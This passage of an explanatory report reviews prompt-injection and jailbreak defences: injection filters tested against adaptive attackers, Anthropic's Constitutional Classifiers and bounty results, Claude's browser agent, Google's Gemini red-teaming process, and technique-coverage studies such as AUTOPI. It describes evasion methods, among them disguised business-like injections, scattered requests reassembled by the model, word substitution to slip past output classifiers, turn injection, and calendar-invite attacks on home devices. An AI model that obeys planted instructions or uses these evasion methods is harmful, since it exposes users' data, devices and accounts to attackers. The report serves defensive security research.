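PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, so a developer who ran only that test would have judged it secure. It was also the most resistant to the adaptive search, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Protect AI's filter reduced task completion just as much and gave much less protection. PromptGuard had almost no effect on task completion but stopped almost no attacks.

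The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of filter. Against GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no filter and in 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would break this model too, though they did not test that.

They compared the search program with people on 29 scenarios that both had attacked. These scenarios covered several of the defences, not only filters. The program succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This compares one run of the program with hundreds of people, and several independent runs would probably have done better. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two.

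The competition's success rates per submission are a poor guide to how well a filter works. Participants attacked six models with and without PromptGuard, and for five of the six the success rate was higher with the filter. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, it rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. PromptGuard seems unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who attacked each version and how much they had already learned.

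### Why harmful instructions can look harmless

Many of the successful injections in these experiments read like ordinary business text, such as a note about company policy that asks for one extra step. Nasr and colleagues argue that a filter can't catch such text out of context without also flagging a lot more harmless text. In the earlier example, a colleague asks for budget figures by Thursday, and an attacker who wanted those figures would write the same way. A filter that reads only the message can't check whether the colleague exists, whether the company has such a policy, or how the user wants the request handled.

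If this explanation is right, attackers should be able to defeat a filter by changing how a request sounds while keeping its purpose. *SafeHarbor* (2026) tested this on records of harmful agent behaviour. The safety filter LlamaGuard detected 90% of the originals but only 30% after a program disguised them. GPT-4o, a larger general-purpose model in the same role, dropped from 99% to 82%. Understanding the text better seems to help, but it doesn't solve the problem.

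*When the Manual Lies* (2026) found similar results for instructions planted in the descriptions of an agent's tools. The attackers described a harmful step as necessary for the tool to work. Filters based on LlamaGuard reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o by only about 15%, and the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro went up. The paper speculates that the filter's own instructions may have interfered with Gemini's trained caution.

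Abdelnabi and colleagues think future filters should use context as well as wording. Such a filter would check whether an instruction addresses the user or the assistant, whether the action fits the current task, and whether the user asked for it. These checks might distinguish the colleague's request from an attack if the user only wanted a summary. They would be less useful when the user has told the agent to deal with whatever comes in, because almost any reasonable request would then fit the task.

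### Newer filters against adaptive attackers

BrowseSafe-Guard was one of the strongest filters on fixed tests in 2026, and Chen and colleagues also tested it against an attacker that adapts. They used 1,024 tasks in which Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite read web pages for a user. The attacker started with an injection from a real website, and a language model revised it after each failure, for up to 64 attempts. If the filter flagged a page, the agent saw a notice instead of the page and continued with the task.

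The filter blocked 94.5% of the pages that contained the original injections. It reduced the share of tasks on which attacks succeeded from 4% to 1.4% at the first attempt, from 79% to 60% within eight attempts, and from 94% to 84% within 64. The filter did better when the attacker had to make the agent change something, such as a file or a message. In those cases, it reduced success within 64 attempts from 82% to 67%.

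The filter also flagged 6.9% of the clean pages and reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 98% to 91%. Against an attacker with 64 attempts, it would therefore prevent attacks on about nine of every 100 tasks, but the agent would complete about seven fewer ordinary tasks per 100. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how often such attackers appear and how much damage they do.

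Even without a filter, some models resisted the same attacker better than Flash-Lite did with one. The attacker succeeded within 64 attempts on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5 and 65% against GPT-5.5. These models cost more to run, but a developer choosing between a better filter and a better model might get more protection from the model.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a similar result for an open-source filter, which caught 19 of 20 attacks at first and none of the 20 once the attacker took its design into account. The sample is tiny, but the project's own developer reported the failure, which is still unusual. *PIDS-Bench* (September 2026), a benchmark for injection filters, explicitly excludes adaptive attackers.

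Part of the reason may be that adaptive tests take more work to run and are harder to repeat. *PISmith* (2026) tries to make them easier by training an automated red-teamer with reinforcement learning. This training is difficult against a strong defence because nearly every attempt fails, so the attacker gets almost no reward to learn from. PISmith therefore adjusts the training to keep the attacks varied and give the rare successes more weight.

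*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried for hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model, making more than 20,000 attacks on nine combinations of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. But an output filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user could see it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

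Such a filter has an easier task than the others. The developer knows which secrets the model holds, so the code can search for them without judging whether a request is suspicious, and an attacker cannot persuade it to ignore them. But a developer cannot list every harmful email an agent might send or every file it should not delete.

### What filters are still good for

Filters are inexpensive, and most attackers are less persistent than those in these experiments. BrowseSafe-Guard blocked injections from real websites 94.5% of the time. The instructions Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were mostly crude and written for any AI system that happened to read them. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks, as one part of a wider defence.

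A separate filter may also catch injections that an agent can recognize as attacks but still follows during a task. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages and, in a separate test, to carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had identified the page as an attack when asked only to classify it.

Another objection to the adaptive tests is that the attackers had unusually good feedback. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program each filter's verdict and confidence score, so it could tell when a failed attempt had come close. Someone who sends an email to a stranger's assistant normally learns nothing unless the attack works. The objection is partly valid for Model Armor, which runs on Google's servers. It is weaker for filters such as PromptGuard and Protect AI's, which an attacker can download and practise on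 privately. The attacker would still have to guess how the agent behind the filter will respond.

Nasr and colleagues also attacked MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search program succeeded 95% of the time when it knew MELON's design and 76% when it had no information about MELON, so keeping the design secret helped but left the defence far from secure.

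Layered defences can also hinder human attackers. In September 2025, HackerOne, a company that pays hackers to report security flaws, and the training platform Hack The Box held a ten-day contest with 11 challenges. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that about 98% of active players solved the first challenge, but only 34% solved the last, which combined several safeguards and required several steps.

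These percentages exaggerate the drop. Bozdemir and colleagues counted players as active only if they had solved at least one challenge, which almost guarantees a high rate for the easiest one. About a fifth of the active players never tried the last challenge. Of the 170 who did, 74 (44%) solved it. The rate was 59% among those who had already solved at least ten challenges. The challenges also differed in scenario and goal, so the contest does not show how much of the difficulty came from the layers.

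A delay is useful if somebody notices the attacker in the meantime. The false alarms in the earlier example would hide a single attack, but they would normally come from thousands of senders. A team that needed 500 emails to get past the LLMail-Inject judge would stand out if the developer counted alarms by sender. Counting by sender would not work against attackers who keep changing addresses or practise on their own copy of the filter. Developers can also use the time to retrain a filter on the attacks that got through, as Anthropic does with its classifiers.

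## Anthropic's classifiers: filters retrained after red-teaming

Anthropic has published the strongest evidence that filters can withstand attackers who adapt. Its Constitutional Classifiers protect Claude only against jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Paid testers attacked two generations of these filters for thousands of hours, and Anthropic redesigned the filters after learning how attackers got past the first generation. The company also uses filters against injections in its browser agent, where the evidence is more mixed.

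### From written rules to a trained filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a list of rules in plain English, called a constitution. The rules describe both what the filter should block, such as advice on purifying restricted chemicals, and what it should allow, such as school chemistry. Without rules on what to allow, the filter tends to block harmless questions on the same subject.

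A language model without safety training then wrote questions to match the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers expanded this set by translating and rewording the examples and adding known jailbreak techniques. An automated red-teamer wrote more attacks, and outside contractors supplied ordinary requests. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new training data without waiting to collect real attacks.

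The researchers trained two language models on this data. The input classifier checks the user's prompt. The output classifier checks the answer while Claude is writing it, so users don't have to wait for the filter to check a finished answer. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and if the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

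The output classifier produces a raw score z_t after each token t, and the function σ converts that score into a probability. The simplest training method adjusts σ(z_t) at each token separately, which is stable. In use, however, only the highest probability so far matters, because the system can't reverse a decision to stop. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained on a mixture, (1 − ω) σ(z_t) + ω max σ(z_τ), where the maximum covers all tokens up to t. They raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training, moving from the stable method to one that matches how the classifier is used.

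### A private bounty and a public challenge

Anthropic invited 405 people to a private bounty programme run with HackerOne, and about 183 actively participated. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that makes a model answer nearly every question in a subject area. Sharma and colleagues chose this goal because a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers to many questions. The testers received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail of a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

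The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report included answers to all ten questions. One appeared to, but it relied on a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer. More than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question, but only four included one to the hardest. Some of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest, because testers had reworded questions to sound harmless or had made the model write so much that it picked up points from the automatic grader.

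This version was also far too strict for everyday use. It refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, and a filter that strict would be expected to be hard to get past.

To see what each part contributed, Sharma and colleagues tested a sample of the bounty prompts on several configurations. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. The input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. The first two rates are probably low because testers had changed the questions so much while trying to avoid the filters.

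A later version, based on a smaller model and trained only on chemical weapons, was practical to run. In a test with thousands of attacks that used techniques missing from its training data, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and fewer than 5% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 real conversations, and by more for questions about chemistry. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Some of the attacks were designed to get past classifiers, but the set was fixed, so the test didn't include an attacker who could adapt.

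In February 2025 Anthropic put a protected version of Claude online for a week and challenged the public to get answers to eight questions. Four participants succeeded, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### Checking the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) identifies two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request across harmless text and have the model reassemble it. They could also make the model replace revealing words in its answer, so that the answer looked innocent to the output classifier, which had not seen the question.

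These disguises make the model less useful to the attacker. One attack lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. The gap between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

The researchers' solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the answer in the context of the question as the model writes it. They took an input classifier trained in the usual way and had it read the answers too, so the improvement came from giving the filter more information, not from retraining it on the new attacks. However, having a larger model read every answer increased the compute needed for filtering by about 50%.

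To save compute, Cunningham and colleagues added a first check that uses less of it than the classifier. This check examines all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier. A false alarm at this stage uses some extra compute but doesn't lead to a refusal, so the developers can set the threshold low.

In the final version, the cheap check is a linear probe. Claude computes the internal activity that the probe reads anyway to write its answer, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost. At each token, it calculates σ(w · a + b), where a is a long list of numbers describing the internal activity, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Two details of the training made a large difference:

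- The researchers averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not trigger the filter.
- They gave the most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. A harmful and a harmless exchange can begin with the same words, and this weighting avoids penalising the probe for treating the shared opening as harmless.

If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination works better than either part alone, apparently because a probe and a text classifier make different mistakes.

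The table compares four versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Costs are relative to the original design.

| Version | Testers' attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
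| Small, then large exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. In December 2025, Anthropic ran this version on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it flagged 0.05% of queries and sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check. The new design adds less than 1% to the cost of running Claude, assuming the original design added about as much as the 2025 system did.

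Testers found too few vulnerabilities to rank the new versions. They found only one in 198,000 attempts, but that could be luck, since they would have found about four at the original design's rate. The three newer versions together had eight in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the original rate, which is better evidence that the redesign helped. Changes in the testers' questions and rewards between versions may explain some of the difference.

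The new design also accounts for less of the drop in refusals than Cunningham and colleagues suggest. They compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but when they compared the two designs themselves, the original's rate was only 0.073%.

Failing to find a universal jailbreak in a bounty programme does not prove that none exists. Experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two exchange classifiers, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

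### Claude's browser agent

Anthropic's Chrome extension lets Claude read pages, click links and fill in forms using the user's own logins, so it has to withstand injections as well as jailbreaks. Before the pilot began in August 2025, Anthropic tested the extension on 123 prepared attacks. Willison (2025) quotes a 23.6% success rate for the attacks when Claude acted without asking for approval. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that added safeguards reduced this to 11.2%. The safeguards included limiting which sites Claude could visit and asking users to confirm risky steps such as purchases, so filters were not responsible for all of the improvement.

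By November 2025, Anthropic had added probes that scan tool results for injections. When a probe detects a likely attack, the system warns Claude to treat the content with suspicion. Anthropic tested the safeguards with an adaptive program that combined attack techniques known to work and made 100 attempts in each test environment. The company reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with these safeguards.

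The tests soon became too easy for newer models. In July 2026, The Decoder reported that no attack had succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. When the extension became available on all paid plans in August, three recent models resisted every attack in the pilot's evaluation, even without filters. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced a replacement evaluation with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers.

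| Date | Model | Attacks | Success without added safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version | 123 prepared cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Adaptive program, 100 attempts per environment | – | about 1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Professional red-teamers' attacks | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Professional red-teamers' attacks | 3.8% | 0% |
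| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Professional red-teamers' attacks | – | 0.3% |

Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts behind the August 2026 figures. The figures exclude attacks that never reached the model, for example because Claude did not open the page containing them.

Claude Opus 4.5 was tested twice with the November 2025 safeguards, and the attack success rate rose from about 1% in the first test to 16.7% in the second. Anthropic also changed the model's settings and the grading between the tests, but stronger attacks probably explain much of the increase. In the second test, the old probes stopped only about one in 20 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

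The safeguards of August 2026 did much better. They include improved probes and a classifier that compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's original request and blocks actions that don't match. Most of the progress still came from the model itself. Without safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5. Anthropic adds each successful attack to a library that it uses to train later models and filters, so the newest ones may have been trained on attacks much like those in the test. The announcement gives no false-positive rate, so it is unclear how much legitimate work the new classifier blocks.

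The tests cover only attacks through text that Claude reads. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in the Chrome extension itself that let other installed extensions trigger some of Claude's built-in tasks.

### Newer models on other tasks

Safeguards made less difference when Claude operated a whole computer through its screen. VentureBeat reported that attackers targeting the model Anthropic released in February 2026 succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

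Since then the models themselves have improved a lot. In October, Anthropic (2026) published results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model intended for uses such as browsing. On the Gray Swan benchmark based on the 2026 competition, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 7.1% of the time, compared with 83.2% for Haiku 4.5. The rate for the larger Opus 5.5 was 1.0%. These figures are for models without added safeguards. But when Haiku 5.5 operated a computer through its screen, the rate was 24.4%.

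The same model, Haiku 5.5, looked much safer against a different attacker. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it 200 times in each of 54 coding and computer-use scenarios. Fewer than one in 1,000 attempts succeeded against Haiku 5.5. Even at one in 1,000, the chance that at least one of 15 independent attempts succeeds would be only about 1.5%. The two tests use different scenarios, but the benchmark's attacks probably also exploit weaknesses that the trained attacker missed.

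Outside researchers have confirmed that Haiku 5.5 is hard to mislead, at least on simpler tasks. Damianakis and Psounis attacked it with four adaptive programs on the AgentDojo benchmark, and none succeeded in more than 6.2% of scenarios. Their own program, AUTOPI, succeeded in more than 70% of scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model.

### Why the weapons filters held up better

Part of the difference from the academic tests comes from scoring. Nasr and colleagues, who broke most of the filters they tested, counted a scenario as lost after one successful attack. Anthropic offered its bounties for a strategy that worked on nearly every question. If one sufficiently detailed answer had counted as a failure, the 2025 filter would have failed dozens of times. Anthropic's standard makes sense for weapons, where a single answer is rarely enough to build anything, but it makes the filter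 look stronger than the single-success standard would.

Weapons advice is also relatively easy to detect with a filter. Detailed instructions for making a restricted chemical are dangerous whoever asks for them, so the filter needs little information about the user. A useful answer has to contain specific technical details, and disguising them tends to make the answer less useful.

Anthropic also used more capable filters. Many of the filters that failed in academic tests were small models, while the one in the 2025 bounty was a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model it protected. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers and more varied training data gave better protection. Attackers couldn't download the filters and practise on them privately, although Anthropic explained the design to the bounty participants and told them which of their answers had passed.

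Action against individual accounts cannot explain the bounty results, because testers could keep trying after the filter blocked them, but it should make the filters more effective in ordinary use. A customer who sent thousands of suspicious requests about weapons would stand out, and Anthropic can ban accounts, as it did after the Claude Code espionage campaign. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company keeps conversations with its Fable models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. It also sends many flagged questions about biology and cybersecurity to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing them. False alarms therefore disrupt users less, so the company can use a more sensitive filter.

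### What carries over to injections

Some of these advantages disappear when the attack is an injection. Whether an action is harmful depends on context, since forwarding a contract is useful if the user asked for it but theft if the instruction came from a web page. The attacker may need only one success. Injections can also be short. When Damianakis and Psounis tried many techniques against Qwen3.6-35B, the successful injections had a median length of 31 words. Banning accounts may not help, because whoever wrote the web page or email may not have one.

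The idea of judging an answer together with its question does carry over to agents. Anthropic's action classifier similarly compares an action with the user's request, but it has to decide before the action takes place. A filter can stop a weapons answer halfway through and still prevent most of the harm, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

Retraining on successful attacks is harder to get right for injections, because the same words can be legitimate in one place and hostile in another. For example, Damianakis and Psounis relay Anthropic's finding that early versions had become more likely to follow instructions in text a user pasted. A test that covered only tool results would have missed this and shown an improvement.

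Narrow training data can cause a similar problem. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study in which researchers trained a model on additional attacks that mostly followed two templates. The success rate of a different family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Anthropic now collects attacks for its library from its own automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. Combining these sources should make the training data more varied than relying on any one of them.

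## Google's continuous testing of Gemini

Google runs a similar cycle for Gemini, the family of models that powers its assistant in Gmail, Docs and Calendar. It has described in some detail how it finds new attacks and trains against them, but it publishes few results.

### The tests of May 2025

In May 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a report on how it had attacked Gemini with indirect injections and then trained it to resist them. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes the test scenario. A fictitious user chats with an agent that can read and send email, and mentions something private, such as a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the private information to the attacker instead of just summarising the email.

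The attacker does not know what the user has told the agent, so Google tests each finished email on a varied set of conversations. The email has to extract whatever private detail each conversation contains, and the success rate is the share of conversations in which it does. Nasr and colleagues set an easier task, since their search program could write a separate injection for each scenario. Google's test is closer to an attack in which a criminal sends one email to thousands of strangers.

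Programs write the emails. Google described three, which differ in what they change and in what they learn from a failed attempt.

| Automated attacker | What it changes | What it learns from each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic | A language model rewrites the email | The probability that the agent will comply |
| Beam search | The program adds meaningless fragments to a blunt request | The probability that the agent will comply |
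| Tree of attacks with pruning | A language model pursues several rewrites at once and drops the weakest | Only the agent's reply |

Outsiders normally cannot see the probabilities that the actor-critic and beam-search programs use. Google deliberately gave these programs access to them, because the failure of a weak attack is little evidence that the target is secure.

Google DeepMind then tried several defences, some from the research literature and some of its own. They considerably reduced the success rate of fixed attacks. Two that did well were spotlighting, which marks retrieved text as data, and self-reflection, in which the model checks its own work for signs of manipulation. Both became much less effective once the attackers could adapt to them. This is likely because both rely on the judgement of the model under attack, so an email that can mislead the model about its task can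 also mislead it about the defence.

Google DeepMind also used its automated attackers to produce conversations containing successful injections, then trained Gemini on them to do what the user had asked and ignore the planted text. According to Damianakis and Psounis, it used a broad variety of attacks because a model trained on hand-written ones may not resist others. Google DeepMind reported that this adversarial training lowered the attack success rate for Gemini 2.5 without significantly affecting its performance on normal tasks. It acknowledged that no model is immune and said it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive.

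Later tests by outsiders suggest that Gemini still had many weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest of the 13 models to mislead in Gray Swan's 2026 competition, and when no filter was present, the search program of Nasr and colleagues eventually succeeded against it in every scenario. The same model might have done even worse without the training, so these results don't show that the training failed, but they do show that a claim of improvement is little evidence of how secure a model is.

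The 2025 figures are out of date. Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5 with a series of newer models, and many of the strongest automated attackers of 2026 are trained with reinforcement learning, which none of the three programs in the table used.

### How Google Workspace turns one attack into many

Google's June 2025 post *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* described several layers of defence around Gemini in Workspace, the office suite that includes Gmail, Docs and Calendar. Classifiers look for malicious instructions in incoming content, and reminders in the model's input tell it to stick to the user's task. Other layers remove suspicious links from answers and ask the user to confirm risky actions.

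Layers like these go out of date as attackers find ways around them. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) explains how Google updates them. Gavish, who works on Google's generative AI security team, writes that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

Google learns of new attacks from four sources: its human red team, its automated red team, outside researchers and public reports. It pays researchers who report flaws, and invites some of them to live events where they attack features before release. Staff also watch blogs, news and social media for published attacks and try them on Google's own products. They could pick up an attack on a competitor's assistant, such as EchoLeak, this way.

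Google's staff reproduce each attack and check that it is not a duplicate. They catalogue its technique and impact and assign it to the people responsible for a fix. A program called Simula then writes variants, which serve as new training and test data. Gavish reports that this workflow has increased the generation of such data by 75%. That figure measures output, not whether the resulting defences work better.

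The defences take different amounts of work to update. Fixed rules are the fastest to update because staff only have to change a configuration. These rules cover when the user must confirm an action, which links may appear, and which tools the agent may use one after another. Staff can also block a particular pattern of text as a stopgap, but an attacker may get around the block by rewording the attack. Trained classifiers need retraining on new variants of an attack. Where Google uses a general language model as a filter, staff rewrite its instructions and keep the version that scores best. Training Gemini itself takes longer than changing a rule, but it can help everywhere the model reads untrusted text.

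To measure how much a new defence helps, Google simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other Workspace features with and without the defence. This is better than comparing two releases, because everything else stays the same. It also tests the whole product and not just the filter, so an attack that gets past a classifier but doesn't change the model's behaviour does not count as a success.

Google keeps some of the synthetic examples out of training and uses them for validation, which guards against a classifier that has memorised individual examples. But if variants of one catalogued attack end up in both sets, a good score shows only that the classifier recognises new variants of attacks it was trained on. Gavish does not specify how Google divides the data. A harder test would keep every variant of some attacks out of training. Nayan and colleagues did something similar when they left out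 one whole attack program at a time.

### One discovery and its likely path

Gavish does not follow any single attack through this process or give success rates. A well-known case from 2025 shows how an outside discovery might enter the process. Nassi, Cohen and Yair, of Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach, planted instructions in a Google Calendar invitation. They used this method to make Gemini delete a user's appointments, steal emails and reveal the user's location. In an apartment with connected devices, they also made it open the windows and switch on the boiler.

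The researchers demonstrated 14 attack scenarios and rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical. They told Google, which deployed dedicated mitigations before the work became public. They reassessed the risk and found that mitigations could reduce it to between very low and medium.

In the process Gavish describes, staff would first reproduce the attack and enter it in the catalogue by technique and impact, in this case control over devices in a home. A rule could quickly give some protection, for example by requiring confirmation before Gemini opens a window after reading an invitation. Meanwhile, Simula would generate variants of the attack for the classifiers and for Gemini's own training.

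Variants of an attack matter because an attacker can get the same result by another route. *Attacks on Gemini*, an article by the security vendor Kaspersky, describes two SafeBreach studies as an example of an arms race between filters and workarounds. In one example, a single text message gets Gemini to open windows or start a Zoom call. A fix that covered only calendar invitations would not stop this attack, but one that kept untrusted text from opening the windows might stop attacks by either route.

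### Why Google rewards new techniques

A process like this depends on what the automated red-teamer finds, and a red-teamer rewarded only for success tends to repeat a few tricks. In October 2026, Google published a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and a longer document, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Citing the longer document, Damianakis and Psounis report in the *AUTOPI* paper that Google now rewards its red-teamer for fundamentally different ways of manipulating the model, not for new wordings.

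Rewarding differences in wording would be much easier, since a program can measure how far apart two texts are, but a red-teamer can exploit such a measure. Damianakis and Psounis cite earlier work in which automated attackers made their injections look more varied by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text at the beginning. A model trained on these injections would learn about only one weakness, even though the strings differ.

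To decide what counts as a different technique, Damianakis and Psounis use a published list of 34 techniques with 132 subdivisions, and have three separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 label each successful attack. Compared with labels that one of the researchers had settled by hand, a single run found 87% of the correct subdivisions, and 89% of those it assigned were right. That seems accurate enough to compare attackers, though a red-teamer trained using these labels might learn to exploit the mistakes.

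Trying a wider range of attack techniques usually breaks fewer scenarios. *AUTOPI* tested two versions of its program against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, with 529 attempts per scenario. One version refined an attack already known to work well on the benchmark, and it broke 67.0% of the scenarios using 20 of the 34 techniques. The other worked through all 34 techniques and broke 42.9% of the scenarios; its successful attacks used 31 of them.

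They also cite results from ASPIRE, another red-teaming program, that show the same trade-off more sharply. A search that only refined promising attacks had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. One that only explored had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81. (ASPIRE counts a vulnerability as a particular combination of method, setting and consequence.)

Which search is better depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know how likely one determined attacker is to succeed should let its red-teamer exploit the best trick available. For training data, the wider search looks more useful, because the developer can train only against tricks that someone has found, and can generate more examples of those later. Damianakis and Psounis cite a study of jailbreaks in which models resisted unfamiliar attacks better when a training set of the same size covered more skills.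 They did not train a model on their own attacks, so the benefit for injections is still mostly inferred.

A red-teamer rewarded only for novelty could fill the catalogue with attacks that rarely work, while real attackers kept using common methods. The reward therefore has to depend on success as well. How Google balances novelty and success will affect which weaknesses it fixes first in the next Gemini.

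### A robustness score of 60%, or 36%

Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, a fast, inexpensive model, three weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* claims a "significant leap" in resistance to prompt injection, as measured by Gray Swan, but gives no figure.

Damianakis and Psounis cite more informative figures from the Gemini 4 report. In a set of tool-use scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios when the attacker had 150 attempts at each. It withstood an attacker restricted to turn injection, in which planted text imitates a new turn in the conversation, in only 36% of the same scenarios.

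The general attacker can use any technique, including turn injection, so in principle it should do at least as well. It presumably did worse because it spent most of its attempts on other techniques. If it had divided 150 attempts equally among the 34 techniques on the *AUTOPI* list, each would have got four or five, which is very few for a technique that works only after careful refinement.

Damianakis and Psounis express the problem as a minimum. Let R_c(f) be the share of scenarios in which a model f resists the best attacker limited to technique class c. A test that covers only some classes, S, can find the lowest R_c(f) within S. The lowest value over all classes may be lower but never higher, so leaving out a class can make the model look safer but never less safe.

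Even the minimum is optimistic when an attacker can switch techniques, because the two attackers may have broken different scenarios. Together they broke at least 64% of the scenarios and possibly all of them, since 40% and 64% add up to more than 100%. The share that withstood both is therefore between zero and 36%, and the same share would withstand someone who made 300 attempts, half with each technique.

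The gap's reliability depends partly on the number of scenarios. With 250, the model would have resisted attack in 150 against the general attacker and 90 against the restricted attacker, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With 25, the counts would be 15 and nine, and a second run might narrow the gap considerably. The restricted attacker may also have received better instructions for its one technique than the general attacker had for any of its own, which would change the explanation for the gap but would not make the weakness less real.

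The result is also compatible with Google's claim of a significant leap. Gemini 3.8 Flash could be much more robust than its predecessor on Gray Swan's mix of attacks and still have a serious weakness to one class of attack, because a single score averages over whichever techniques the test includes. The 36% is more useful to the developer because it identifies where the next round of training should start.

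Even when few attacks succeed, they can be of many kinds. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the widest AUTOPI search succeeded in only six of 97 scenarios, but its successes covered five of the six classes in the taxonomy, so one repair would not have fixed them all. Defences can also lower the success rate without removing many vulnerabilities. In the ASPIRE tests, PIGuard reduced the attack success rate more than MELON or spotlighting did, but it removed just 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, compared with 18.8% for MELON. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked.

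### What outsiders cannot check

Anyone with access to Gemini can attack it and publish the result, as Gray Swan's participants do, but they cannot easily tell which defence stopped a failed attack in Workspace. A classifier may have removed the email, a rule may have blocked the tool call, or Gemini may have ignored the instruction. Google can switch off each defence and compare the results, but Gavish publishes none of these comparisons. He also doesn't give false-positive rates or say how long Google typically takes to fix a vulnerability after an attack is discovered, so outsiders cannot judge whether the process keeps pace with attackers.

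Damianakis and Psounis note that, for Gemini 4, Google has published neither its list of attack techniques nor the share of them that its red-teamer got to work. The claim that the program finds new techniques therefore depends on Google's own definition of "new". Outsiders cannot compare the program's coverage with that of another developer's program, or tell whether turn injection was the weakest class or only the weakest that Google reported.

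Google has a reason to keep some of this private, since a list of attacks that still work would help attackers. But publishing success rates for broad classes of technique would reveal much less than publishing the attacks. Damianakis and Psounis recommend that all developers report success rates by class, with the number of attempts for each. Google could probably do so with little extra work, because its staff already sort every attack in the Workspace catalogue by technique and impact.

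## GPT-Red: OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI has published more than Google has about how well its automated attacker works. GPT-Red is a language model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections and then used to train its products to resist them. OpenAI announced it in July 2026 in a post (OpenAI, *GPT‑Red*, 2026) and a paper (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). Wallace also led the 2024 paper on the instruction hierarchy.

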